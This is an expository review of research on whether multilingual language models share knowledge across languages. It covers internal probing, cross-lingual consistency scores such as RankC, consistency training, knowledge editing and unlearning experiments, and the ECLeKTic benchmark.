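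The mix of languages in training affects which languages appear in a model's layers. BLOOM's middle layers gave a mix of English, French, Spanish and other Latin-script languages, even when the question was in Chinese. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models on a Chinese fill-in-the-blank task and found more English in the late layers of the one trained only on parallel text than in those of the one trained on general multilingual text.

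The method of measurement also affects how much English appears in a model's internal states. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three probes to the same states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer, because middle layers may encode information differently from the last one. The third matches each state to the language whose text usually produces similar states, without decoding words. On open-ended questions, the logit lens indicated far more English than the other two, which mostly indicated the language of the question.

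Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each probe gives a partial view and that none directly reveals a single internal language. The tuned lens may bias its readings towards the language the model is about to answer in, so they do not simply prefer the probes that show less English.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, altered the models' internal states. They looked for sentences that a model translated well between one pair of languages, such as from Hindi into English, but badly between another, such as from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the internal state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence, since any effect that this also produced could not be specific to the original sentence's content.

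In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, copying states from prompts that asked for English had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16 it switched much of the output to English, and a state from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. Content began to matter at layer 17. On four-option reading questions, copying the state from the same question raised accuracy from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17, while a state from a different question left it at about chance. The choice between closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came only around layer 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths, though the steps in Llama were more gradual.

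Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as an English default that appears before the content does. This resembles Lindsey and colleagues' finding that English is Haiku's default output. But other well-resourced languages in Latin script also switched at about these layers, so the signal may not be specific to English. The order is also consistent with an English pivot, because a model that first settled on English and then retrieved an English answer would produce the same sequence. The experiment does show that the signal for the output language can take effect without the content, so the two are at least partly separate.

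It also showed that the extracted features did not capture a language signal that affected the output. Copying a whole state put 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English, but adding and removing the features associated with the two languages at the same layers did so for only 0 to 5 per cent. A count of shared features could likewise miss shared or language-specific activity.

### Model size

Anthropic found more features shared across languages in Haiku than in a smaller model. Studies of open models don't show a consistent increase with size, and none cleanly tests the effect of size.

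Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. They gave multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion, and used the logit lens to compare the probability of each answer in the question's language with that of its English translation. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English version tended to be more probable. In Gemma 2 27B, the version in the question's own language was more probable from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues take this to mean that larger models more often leave the shared space and process each language in its own.

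That inference treats closeness to English as a measure of sharing. The model trained without English is a counterexample, and the disagreement among probes weakens the inference further. Larger models may just depend less on English. However, in many of the comparisons, especially in smaller models, internal states further from English went with lower accuracy and less transfer. Pushing the internal states towards English also improved the smaller models' results. In those models, at least, much of the usable knowledge seems to be in the English-like space.

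Bogdanov and Huang (2026) compared features more directly in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked five models to solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and to write out their reasoning. They kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, extracted features from several layers, and counted how many of the 128 active features were the same in two languages.

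| Model | Parameters | Problems solved in all six languages | Active features shared between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 151 | from 11–15% up to 50–62% in deeper layers |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 202 | nearly the same as Qwen3-1.7B |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 137 | 87–96% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 63 | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 60 | 4–6% |

The equivalent feature overlaps would be lower: two texts that share half of their active features have an overlap of 33 per cent.

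Only the two Qwen models allow a comparison of sizes within a family, and more than doubling the parameters made almost no difference. The gap between families was very large, which adds to the doubt about whether size explains the difference between Haiku and Anthropic's smaller model. But 1.7 to 4 billion parameters is a narrow range, and an effect might appear only in much larger models. Blum and colleagues varied the size of their tiny models from a tenth to ten times the usual and found that size mattered little. Harrasse and colleagues trained models with 4 layers and with 12, and sharing rose in the middle layers only in those with 12, but the two sizes were also trained on different kinds of text.

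Outward behaviour improves more regularly with model size. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models transferred knowledge between languages better in every family tested, though the gains were smaller among the largest models. This doesn't show that larger models share more internally, since they might also convert answers between languages better or hold more separate copies of each fact.

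Some measures of internal similarity can rise even when nothing is shared. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained separately on a single language and had no parts in common. Their representations of matching sentences were more alike than those of mismatched ones, and the similarity grew as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per model. The measure compares the overall arrangement of internal states, and separate models can arrange the same meanings in similar ways.

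Bogdanov and Huang therefore tested whether shared features were interchangeable by replacing their values in one language with those from another and measuring how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They also trained a second set of features to be alike across languages. This training increased similarity at nearly every layer in all five models, but in Gemma, swapping the new features' values changed the probabilities more at every layer tested.

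In the same results, Llama-3.2-3B solved 60 problems in all six languages, although any two languages shared at most 6 per cent of its active features, averaged over problems. The method may have missed some sharing, since it extracted Llama's features from the smallest set of recordings, about a seventh as many as for Qwen3-4B. But if the figure is roughly right, Llama reached the same answers largely through different features in each language. Gemma shared about 90 per cent, but an outsider comparing only final answers could not have told the two models apart on a problem they both solved.

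## Scores for giving the same answer in different languages

Several scores measure how well a model's answers match across languages, and they differ in what they count as agreement. They all tend to rise when a model simply knows more, so a high score is weak evidence for shared concepts.

### Comparing ranked answers

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced RankC (ranking-based consistency), a widely used score. Earlier work had counted only the facts that a model got right in both languages, whereas RankC also counts agreement on wrong answers.

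The researchers gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "Steve Jobs worked for", and about ten possible endings. They ranked the endings by the probability the model assigned to each, then compared the rankings in two languages. Comparing the probabilities directly would be misleading, because they can differ greatly even when the model has learned the fact. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 12B, which assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" but only 0.13 after the German translation.

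For a question with N candidate answers, P@j is the proportion of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The score for the question is a weighted average of these proportions:

score = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e^0)

The weights add up to 1, and each is about 2.7 times the next, so the first few places matter most. RankC is the average score over all questions.

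Qi and colleagues give an example in which a model ranks three candidate answers to a question about the original language of *The Godfather*. It ranks them Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish.

| j | Top j in English | Top j in Spanish | P@j | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | Italian | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | Italian, Russian | 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
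| 3 | all three | all three | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The score is 0.88, although the film is in English and the model's first choice is wrong in both languages.

The RankC score expected by chance depends on the number of candidates. Two random rankings score 16 per cent on average with ten candidates and 38 per cent with four. With ten candidates, two languages that always agree on the first choice score at least 63 per cent. A RankC of 40 per cent therefore indicates some agreement beyond chance on a ten-candidate test but almost none on a four-candidate test.

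Models tested in 2023 scored poorly on 6,792 questions in 17 languages, with about ten candidate answers each. The average RankC over all pairs of languages was 32 per cent for XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large, and 25 per cent for BLOOM-3B. Across a wider set of 53 languages, RankC correlated at about 0.7 with the proportion of word fragments that two languages share, but only at 0.28 to 0.40 with how closely the languages are related. For example, BLOOM-3B answered correctly in Russian that David Cameron worked in London, but answered "Moscow" in Ukrainian. The two languages are closely related, but the Russian and Ukrainian versions of this question share few word fragments.

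Qi and colleagues concluded that facts may spread between languages mostly in a shallow way, through shared pieces of words. Their correlation supports this surface-link explanation for small models of that period, but does not rule out deeper sharing.

### Model size since 2023

In the same study, larger models were more accurate but hardly more consistent. In the BLOOM family, accuracy rose from 21.1 per cent at 560 million parameters to 26.0 per cent at 3 billion and 27.8 per cent at 7.1 billion, while RankC rose only from 23.1 to 25.2 and then 26.3.

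The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because both numbers rose at every step and the study's nine models rank in the same order by RankC as by accuracy. The RankC formula ignores which answer is right, but in practice the score is not independent of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues tested newer open models in two sizes. They used a version of the same factual test and a set of four-option exam questions, and measured RankC between English and each other language. Averaged over those languages, the scores for the smaller and larger model in each family were:

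| Models | RankC, facts | Accuracy outside English, facts | RankC, exams | Accuracy outside English, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 39.0, 41.9 | 35.1, 38.6 | 68.6, 68.6 | 58.9, 58.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 37.7, 38.9 | 34.3, 36.4 | 71.2, 76.1 | 61.9, 67.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 39.0, 42.2 | 33.6, 38.3 | 65.0, 73.6 | 47.1, 62.3 |

Larger models are only slightly more consistent on factual questions, much as in 2023. On exam questions, consistency rose clearly with size in two of the three families, so the 2023 finding does not hold generally. In the third family, Qwen2.5, neither consistency nor accuracy improved.

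These results provide little evidence about Anthropic's claim that larger models share more features, because a larger model that stored its knowledge separately for each language would also give the same answer more often. The models in the table are also small by current standards.

### Overlap between right answers

RankC requires the probability of every candidate, which the APIs for Claude and many other closed models do not provide. A simpler measure needs only the answers. It is the share of the facts a model gets right in English that it also gets right in another language:

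overlap = facts right in both languages / facts right in English

Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, used this kind of measure in CLKT_X, the half of their benchmark that covers real rather than invented people. They drew 400 people at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked about each person's birth date, death date and a place, for a total of 1,200 questions per language. Llama 8B answered about 52 per cent correctly in English and between 48 and 53 per cent in Polish, Chinese, Italian, French and Japanese. They reported overlaps with English of 90 to 94 per cent.

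Those percentages fit the data only if the denominator is the number of questions answered correctly in the other language, rather than in English as in the paper's formula. The smaller model, Llama 1B, answered 252 questions correctly in English and 85 in Japanese, and its reported overlap is 75 per cent. That matches 64 of the 85 Japanese answers, but 64 is only 25 per cent of the 252 English ones. The choice of denominator matters less for Llama 8B, because its accuracy is similar in every language. With English as the denominator, its overlaps are about 86 to 91 per cent.

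Either way, the overlap is far above the chance level. If knowing a fact in French made knowing it in English no more likely, only about 52 per cent of the facts answered correctly in French would also be answered correctly in English. The facts' popularity alone can produce an overlap this high, so the excess is not necessarily due to shared knowledge.

Suppose a model has two wholly separate stores of facts, one for English and one for French. Half of the questions concern popular facts and half concern obscure ones. Because popular facts appear often in both languages, each store contains 90 per cent of them, and each contains 10 per cent of the obscure ones. Within each half, which facts one store contains has no bearing on which facts the other contains. For 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

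| | Popular facts | Obscure facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| Right only in English | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Right only in French | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong in both languages | 5 | 405 | 410 |

The model answers 500 questions correctly in each language, an accuracy of 50 per cent. Of the 500 it gets right in English, it also gets 410 right in French, an overlap of 82 per cent without any sharing. If each store instead contained 95 per cent of the popular facts and 5 per cent of the obscure ones, accuracy would still be 50 per cent but the overlap would be 90.5 per cent, about what Lasik and colleagues measured in Llama 8B.

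This shows only that the overlap cannot rule out separate stores in Llama 8B, not that the model has them. People drawn at random from Wikidata range from the famous to the almost unknown, so a strong popularity effect is likely. A tester could look for it by calculating the overlap separately for popular and obscure facts. In the example, the overlap is 90 per cent for popular facts and 10 per cent for obscure ones, the same as the accuracy in each half, so the apparent sharing disappears. An overlap higher than the accuracy within each half would be better evidence of sharing, if the measure of popularity captured most of what makes a fact easy to learn. The number of articles about a person is only a rough guide to how easy facts about them are to learn.

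Easy questions make the measure even less informative. On CLiKA, an older benchmark that Lasik and colleagues ran for comparison, Llama 8B answered 97 per cent of questions correctly in English and 68 per cent in Chinese. Of the questions it got right in Chinese, it also got 99 per cent right in English, but that figure would have been 97 per cent even if its knowledge in the two languages were unrelated.

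### Holding accuracy fixed

Accuracy affects any score that counts matching answers, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. If a new prompt or model is more consistent than the old one, researchers should first check how much of the improvement comes from additional correct answers.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, test whether higher accuracy alone explains a rise in consistency. They pair answers to the same question in different languages and group the pairs by whether both, one or neither of the answers is right. For the old method, they calculate how often the answers agree within each group. They then apply those rates to the new method's mix of groups, which gives the consistency expected if only accuracy had changed. Any consistency above that level needs another explanation.

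With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Pair of answers | Share of pairs, old method | Agreement, old method | Share of pairs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40% | 98% | 60% |
| One right | 25% | 4% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 35% | 25% | 20% |

The old method's overall consistency is 0.40 × 98 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.35 × 25, or about 49 per cent. The new method's expected consistency is 0.60 × 98 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 25, or about 65 per cent. If its actual consistency is 70 per cent, then 16 points of the increase come from accuracy and the other 5 do not.

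Diskind and colleagues used about 18,000 questions on general facts in 13 languages. They compared a model's direct answers with answers it reached by working through many languages and combining the results. Consistency rose from 49.8 per cent with direct answers to 74.1 per cent with combined ones. The gain in accuracy alone would have raised consistency to 68.1 per cent, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the increase but not the remaining 6.0 points.

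Those 6 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure shared storage. If a model draws on the same set of languages whatever language the question is in, its answers would tend to agree, whether right or wrong. The procedure could therefore increase consistency even if the model stored its knowledge separately for each language.

When a question has one correct answer, two right answers should always agree, and a right answer should never agree with a wrong one. The invented table departs slightly from this pattern to represent mistakes by the judge, which in this study was another language model. With a perfect judge, only pairs in which both answers are wrong could add anything beyond accuracy. Most of the information a consistency score gives about how a model stores facts therefore comes from the model's mistakes, which is where to look for better evidence.

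### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer can also train for consistency directly. Liu and colleagues proposed direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which adjusts a trained model to make it more likely to give the same answers in different languages. DCO needs translated questions and candidate answers, but no labels showing which answers are correct.

In its basic form, the target for each answer is the product of the probabilities that the original model gave it in the two languages, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Canada gives Ottawa 70 per cent and Toronto 30 per cent in English, but Ottawa 40 per cent and Toronto 60 per cent in Chinese. The products are 0.28 and 0.18, so the target in both languages is 61 per cent for Ottawa and 39 per cent for Toronto. The target favours the answer from the language in which the model was more confident.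 Since models tend to be more confident when they are right, this often improves accuracy as well.

Liu and colleagues trained models to align English with one other language at a time. In the largest model of each family they tested, RankC on factual questions held back from training rose by 12 to 17 points, from about 40 per cent. After they trained Qwen2.5 14B on only 390 microeconomics questions, its consistency rose by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, medical genetics and two levels of mathematics, but by only about 3 in world history.

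This looks like a general improvement in how the model uses its knowledge across languages, but all of those subjects used the same format, in which the model picks a letter from A to D. Later results suggest that the format matters a great deal. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of method on three models. DCO, which three of the researchers had helped to develop, was the most reliable, raising RankC by 7 to 20 points when they trained on many languages at once. But training on factual sentences with written-out answers barely improved consistency on lettered exam questions, while training on common-sense questions with lettered options improved it by 4 to 7 points.

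Consistency scores can be very misleading. One of the other methods, which alters a model's internal states as it answers, raised the RankC of one model, Aya, by 26.5 points on the exam questions but lowered its accuracy by 27.2. Aya had begun to choose the same letter almost every time, whatever the question or language.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, found a less extreme version of the same problem. They built a set of nearly 59,000 facts in 12 languages and used it to train two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. DCO added 5.9 points to the RankC of each. They then asked the models to write answers without a list of candidates. OLMo's accuracy improved by 6.3 points in the languages that had been part of the training, but Qwen's fell by 0.6.

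A different method rewarded the models for correct answers, with a bonus for getting a fact right in all 12 languages, and concentrated on facts where the models' answers differed between languages. It raised Qwen's RankC by only 1.6 points, but improved its written answers by 9.4 points in the trained languages and by 8.2 in ten others. Choosing between the two methods by RankC would therefore have favored the one that was worse at making facts available across languages.

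It is unclear whether such training increases internal sharing. In OLMo, von Rad and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of neurons whose activity was most specific to one language. After the reward-based training, fewer of these neurons were specific to Bengali and Swahili, but the number specific to English rose from 1,671 to 2,310. Because the method always selects 1 per cent, it cannot show whether language-specific activity fell overall. The researchers did not alter the neurons to test their function, and did not run this analysis on the DCO models.

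### Closed models with undisclosed training

Even a small chance that a closed model's developer used such training weakens the evidence from a high consistency score, and a large chance can remove most of that evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of models with shared knowledge and 20 per cent of models with separate stores would pass some threshold for consistency without being trained for it. A pass then favours shared knowledge by 3.5 to 1. Now suppose that half of all developers train for consistency, and that 90 per cent of models pass after this training, however they store facts. The overall chance of a pass becomes 80 per cent with shared knowledge and 55 per cent with separate stores, so the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1.

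The second assumption may be too pessimistic. In the open models, consistency also improved on questions that were not in the training set, so the training cannot have worked only by copying individual facts from one language to another. It may have raised RankC by making existing shared knowledge easier to reach, by teaching the models general habits, such as which kind of answer to prefer for a given kind of question, or both.

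An outsider can look for signs of the training by comparing question formats. Its effects carry over poorly between formats, so a model whose answers match across languages much more often on multiple-choice questions than on open ones may have been trained this way. But open questions are also harder, which could explain the gap, and a developer with enough data could prevent the gap by training on many formats.

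A model that correctly answers questions whose right answer depends on the culture may still have been trained for consistency. Asked whether to leave a tip in a restaurant, for example, a model should usually answer yes in English and no in Japanese. Heavy consistency training might erase this difference, but in the 2026 comparison by Qi and colleagues, DCO caused no systematic loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions of this kind. On open questions, there were some losses outside English, the largest being 4.3 points.

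## Changing a fact in one language and checking the others

A model can give matching answers in two languages whether it stores the fact once or separately for each language. Changing the fact in one language might show which. If researchers overwrite a fact in English and the model also gives the new, false answer in Hindi, the two languages probably depended on something in common. If the Hindi answer stays correct, Hindi may have its own copy. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) used this idea to compare consistent answers with shared storage directly.

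### How the test works

Knowledge editing alters some of a model's weights to change its answer to one question while, ideally, leaving everything else the same. Ifergan and colleagues used three methods. Two of them, ROME and MEMIT, treat the model's middle layers as a lookup table. When the model processes "Bach was born in the city of", its internal state at Bach's name acts as a key, and the layer returns a value that helps produce "Leipzig". ROME changes one layer's weights, with as little disturbance as possible, so that the same key returns a value leading to, say, "Vienna". MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. The third method is ordinary fine-tuning of the middle layers on one sentence containing the false answer.

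The researchers took the facts from CLIKE, a set of about 35,000 that they built from Wikidata, covering 13 languages and 7 scripts. Chatbots drafted three differently worded sentences for each kind of fact in each language, and translators or native speakers corrected them. The false answers are true answers to other questions of the same kind, so they are plausible. The researchers tested open models from 2022 to 2024 with about 7 billion parameters. For each language, they edited 500 facts that the model already answered correctly in that language.

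They counted the languages in which a model knows a fact, and the languages in which the false answer appears after an edit in one of them. For a pair of languages, A and B, consistency is the share of facts right in A that are also right in B, as in the overlap formula of Lasik and colleagues. The corresponding measure for edits is:

spread = edits whose false answer also appears in B / successful edits in A

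### Consistent answers, separate edits

In every model, facts were known in more languages on average than edits spread to. The multilingual model BLOOM had the highest averages between languages with different scripts, at 36 per cent for consistency and 8.4 per cent for spread.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because an edit is unlikely to spread to a language in which the model couldn't already answer the question. As a rough correction, even if every edit that spread concerned a fact BLOOM knew in both languages, only about 23 per cent of those shared facts (8.4/36) would have changed together. The same calculation gives 69 per cent for Mistral, an English model, between languages with the same script, where consistency averaged 54.7 per cent and spread averaged 37.6 per cent.

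The two measures sometimes gave opposite results. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian were less consistent with one another than with languages in Latin script, but edits spread more easily among the three. Most models were fairly consistent between Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, but there was little sign that edits spread among those languages.

High spread within a script may come only from shared spelling, since an edit can make the same string of letters more likely after Bach's name. Spelling can't explain all the spread, though, because 28 per cent of Italian edits in BLOOM reached Hindi, which uses a different script. Spread was also relatively high between Hindi and Bengali, which Ifergan and colleagues group as one script although their characters differ.

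The paper gives two different figures for how much accuracy could rise if facts were fully shared across languages. On average, the models gave correct answers for 42.5 per cent of facts in at least one language, but for only 27.6 per cent in their best language. If all those facts were available in the best language, accuracy there could rise by about half, and the body of the paper puts the gain at up to 53 per cent. The abstract gives an increase of "up to 150%", which seems to confuse a rise to about 150 per cent of the old level with a rise by 150 per cent. Even 53 per cent is probably too high, since a lucky guess in any of 13 languages counts as knowledge.

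### Why an edit might not spread

The three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87, so the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of one method. But all three change the middle layers and could share a flaw. They are also imprecise, as Goldman and colleagues complained. Edited models still answered more than 70 per cent of unrelated questions correctly on average, but the edits may have caused considerable accidental damage.

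A more basic problem is that an edit may change the route from an English question to a fact while leaving the fact itself alone. A Hindi question that reaches the same fact by another route would then still get the true answer. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, worked out how much of an edit reaches another language. Suppose ROME makes the English key k₁ return an extra value r. The translated question has a different key, k₂, and receives αr, where

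α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

and C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text. If the keys are identical, α is 1 and the edit takes full effect. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average α was 0.212 for German but only 0.025 for Hindi, so a Hindi question received about a fortieth of the change made for English.

Verma and colleagues then trained the model to make its internal states for translated questions more alike, and repeated the edits. They counted an edit as successful if the model now gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one:

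| Language tested after an English edit | α before | α after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

Success in Hindi barely moved, though it should have risen sharply if mismatched keys were the only obstacle. The values differ too. An edit made directly in Hindi would write a change that points in a largely different direction from the English one, and choosing the best layer separately for each fact reduced this mismatch only slightly. This fits separate stores but doesn't establish them, because many different changes to a layer can produce the same answer, and the extra training also lowered the model's accuracy on a language-understanding test by 4 to 8 points. Verma and colleagues write that their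 results do not rule out shared representations, and that the layer a method edits need not be where the model keeps the fact.

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) conclude in *CLM-Bench* that Chinese and English knowledge occupies separate parts of a model, but their evidence has the same ambiguity. They wrote 1,010 test items rooted in Chinese culture, with English versions, and found that the weight changes for Chinese and English edits had a cosine similarity of only 0.027 to 0.042 (1 would mean the same direction). But for a single fact, the weight change is roughly a value multiplied by a key, so the similarity of two edits is the similarity of their values times that of their keys. If the values were identical and the keys had a similarity of 0.03, the edits would also have a similarity of 0.03. The two languages could therefore produce this result by using different keys to reach one shared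 fact.

### Newer models

The gap between languages also appears in a newer model than those Ifergan and colleagues tested. Verma and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B with AlphaEdit, a newer method, and the model then preferred the false answer in 97 per cent of cases in English and 90 per cent in German, but in only 59 per cent in Hindi and 54 to 58 per cent in Urdu and Chinese. These figures are not comparable with BLOOM's 8.4 per cent, because Ifergan and colleagues used a much stricter measure, which required the model to write the false answer exactly. The newer measure also counts facts that the model never knew in Hindi, for which it may have preferred the false answer even before the edit.

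Hu and colleagues' scores need similar care, because their edits may have hardly spread between languages in either direction. After they made 1,000 English edits in Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, the model scored 75 per cent on the edited facts in English and 44 per cent in Chinese. But when they used another method, PMET, which largely failed to install the edits, the model scored 20 per cent in English and still scored 43 per cent in Chinese. The model could therefore probably reach most of the 44 per cent without any successful edit. After Chinese edits with MEMIT, the model scored 63 per cent in Chinese and 20 per cent in English, no better than its English score with PMET.

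Those editing experiments used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether the gap closes in much larger ones. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied larger models, of 30 and 106 billion parameters, but they switched off parts of the models instead of editing them. These models contain about 6,000 small blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that were more active in languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed.

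Switching off about 20 of these experts removed 48 per cent of the larger model's correct answers, compared with 5 per cent for randomly chosen experts and 7 per cent for experts picked for a different question. For 69 of 381 questions, the model could no longer answer correctly in any language. This is good evidence that several languages depend on some of the same parts to recall a particular fact. It is weaker evidence of how common such sharing is, because the search was designed to find parts shared by the languages in which the model answered correctly. The method also worked much less well on facts that the model knew in over 80 per cent of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that such knowledge is more robust, and separate copies in each language could be one reason.

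### Facts inserted in English

Qi and colleagues tried a few edits in their 2023 study of consistency, before Ifergan and colleagues' experiment. For six questions about four subjects, they used ROME to insert a false answer into BLOOM-3B in English, then compared the probabilities of the true and false answers in other languages. In all six cases, the false answer became more likely than the true one in Spanish and Vietnamese, which had high RankC scores with English. The true answer stayed more likely in Hungarian and Greek, which had low scores. Qi and colleagues suggest that consistency predicts which languages an edit will spread to.

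The underlying probabilities make this less tidy. For "Steve Jobs worked for", with Apple changed to Microsoft, they were:

| Language | Apple, before | Apple, after | Microsoft, before | Microsoft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% | 0.14% | 2.2% | 0.61% |
| Spanish | 40% | 0.12% | 2.9% | 0.90% |
| Vietnamese | 69% | 0.13% | 0.90% | 0.41% |
| Hungarian | 0.008% | 0.002% | 0.0004% | 0.0005% |
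| Greek | 0.84% | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.006% |

Even in English, the edit made Microsoft less likely than before. Microsoft overtook Apple only because Apple's probability fell much further, and the same happened in English for four of the other five questions. In Spanish and Vietnamese too, the edit mainly made the true answer less likely. In Greek, Apple's probability also fell, to about a fourteenth of its earlier level, but comparing the two answers doesn't show this. BLOOM's developers did not include Hungarian or Greek among its training languages, so the contrast may have more to do with how well the model handles a language than with how it stores facts.

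### Removing a fact instead of replacing it

Unlearning methods train a model to stop giving certain information, and researchers can check whether it also disappears in other languages. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented authors in one language. They then trained them, in one language at a time, to reply "I don't know" to questions about some of those authors. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B had learned the facts in Turkish and scored 99 per cent on them in that language but only 11 per cent in English. Unlearning them in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points.

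The model may have learned to refuse when a prompt contains those authors' names, which look much the same in English and Turkish, so this result doesn't show that a shared fact was damaged. Unlearning in Chinese lowered the Turkish score by only 17 points, and for facts taught in Chinese, unlearning in English made no difference on average. Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning mostly changed the later layers, which suggests that it blocked answers more than it erased facts. Whether a change spreads between languages is therefore not enough to tell whether they share a store of facts.

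Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, interpret partial spread more optimistically, as a sign that languages share their facts. Most of the unlearning methods they tried failed outside the language of training. Their own method, which identifies and removes the weight directions associated with a set of facts, did much better. Removing directions shared by several languages made the model forget the facts in all of them, while removing directions specific to one language affected mainly that language. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the same pattern.

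This is the most direct evidence here that facts are stored partly in a form shared across languages and partly separately. An edit computed from one language may miss the shared part, which helps explain why ordinary edits spread so unevenly. The script of the questions still mattered. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed the test for forgetting when the questions were in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when they were in Hindi's usual script. Results also improved from Llama 3 to Llama 4 and from Mixtral to its successor Magistral, though these generations differ in more than size.

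### Closed models

Outsiders cannot edit Claude or GPT in this way, but the open-model results are a reason to give less weight to agreement between languages as evidence of shared concepts in a closed model, especially on well-known facts. BLOOM often gave the same correct answer in two scripts even when editing the fact in one did not change it in the other, and the answers alone did not show which facts would change together. It is unclear how much less weight agreement should get in a model many times BLOOM's size, since the experiments on larger models found at least some shared parts.

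Fine-tuning through an API, where a company offers it, is the nearest substitute. A tester who uses it to overwrite a real fact faces the same difficulty as an editor, because the model may already have a copy of the fact in the target language that competes with the new answer. An invented fact avoids this problem because the model has no older copies of it. If a tester overwrites a real fact, how often the old answer disappears in other languages is worth recording along with how often the new one appears, since BLOOM's Greek answers showed that the old answer can disappear without the new one replacing it.

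## Questions about facts documented in only one language

Outsiders can test a closed model without training it by asking about facts it probably learned in only one language. Goldman and colleagues at Google did this with ECLeKTic, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. A model that stores facts separately for each language should be able to answer such a question in the article's language and should usually fail in the other 11.

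### Building the questions

The researchers started from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia. For each of the 12 languages, they sampled 100 articles that had at least 200 characters of text, at least 100 views that year and no equivalent in the other 11 languages. Google's Gemini then wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article.

Native speakers of each language checked the results. They discarded questions about science or other general knowledge, as well as questions that gave away the answer or made sense only to someone reading the article. They also added details that a foreigner would need. For example, they changed a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" to specify its Israeli adaptation. After machine translation into the other 11 languages, a second group corrected the translations, using English as an intermediate language, and dropped questions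 that could not be translated, such as those about the meaning of a word.

Of up to 1,200 questions, 384 remained, or 4,608 counting each language version separately. The 384 questions are unevenly distributed, with 64 from Hindi Wikipedia and only 16 from German.

Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German, had an article in German but in none of the other 11 languages. A model should need what it learned from German text to name him when asked in Japanese. The model receives only the question, without the article or a web search. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks the answer against a translation of the article's text.

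### Overall success and the transfer score

ECLeKTic has two scores. Overall success is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. The transfer score considers only the questions the model answers correctly in the source language, and is the share of those that it also answers correctly in the target language. A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a high transfer score if it answers the same ones correctly in every language.

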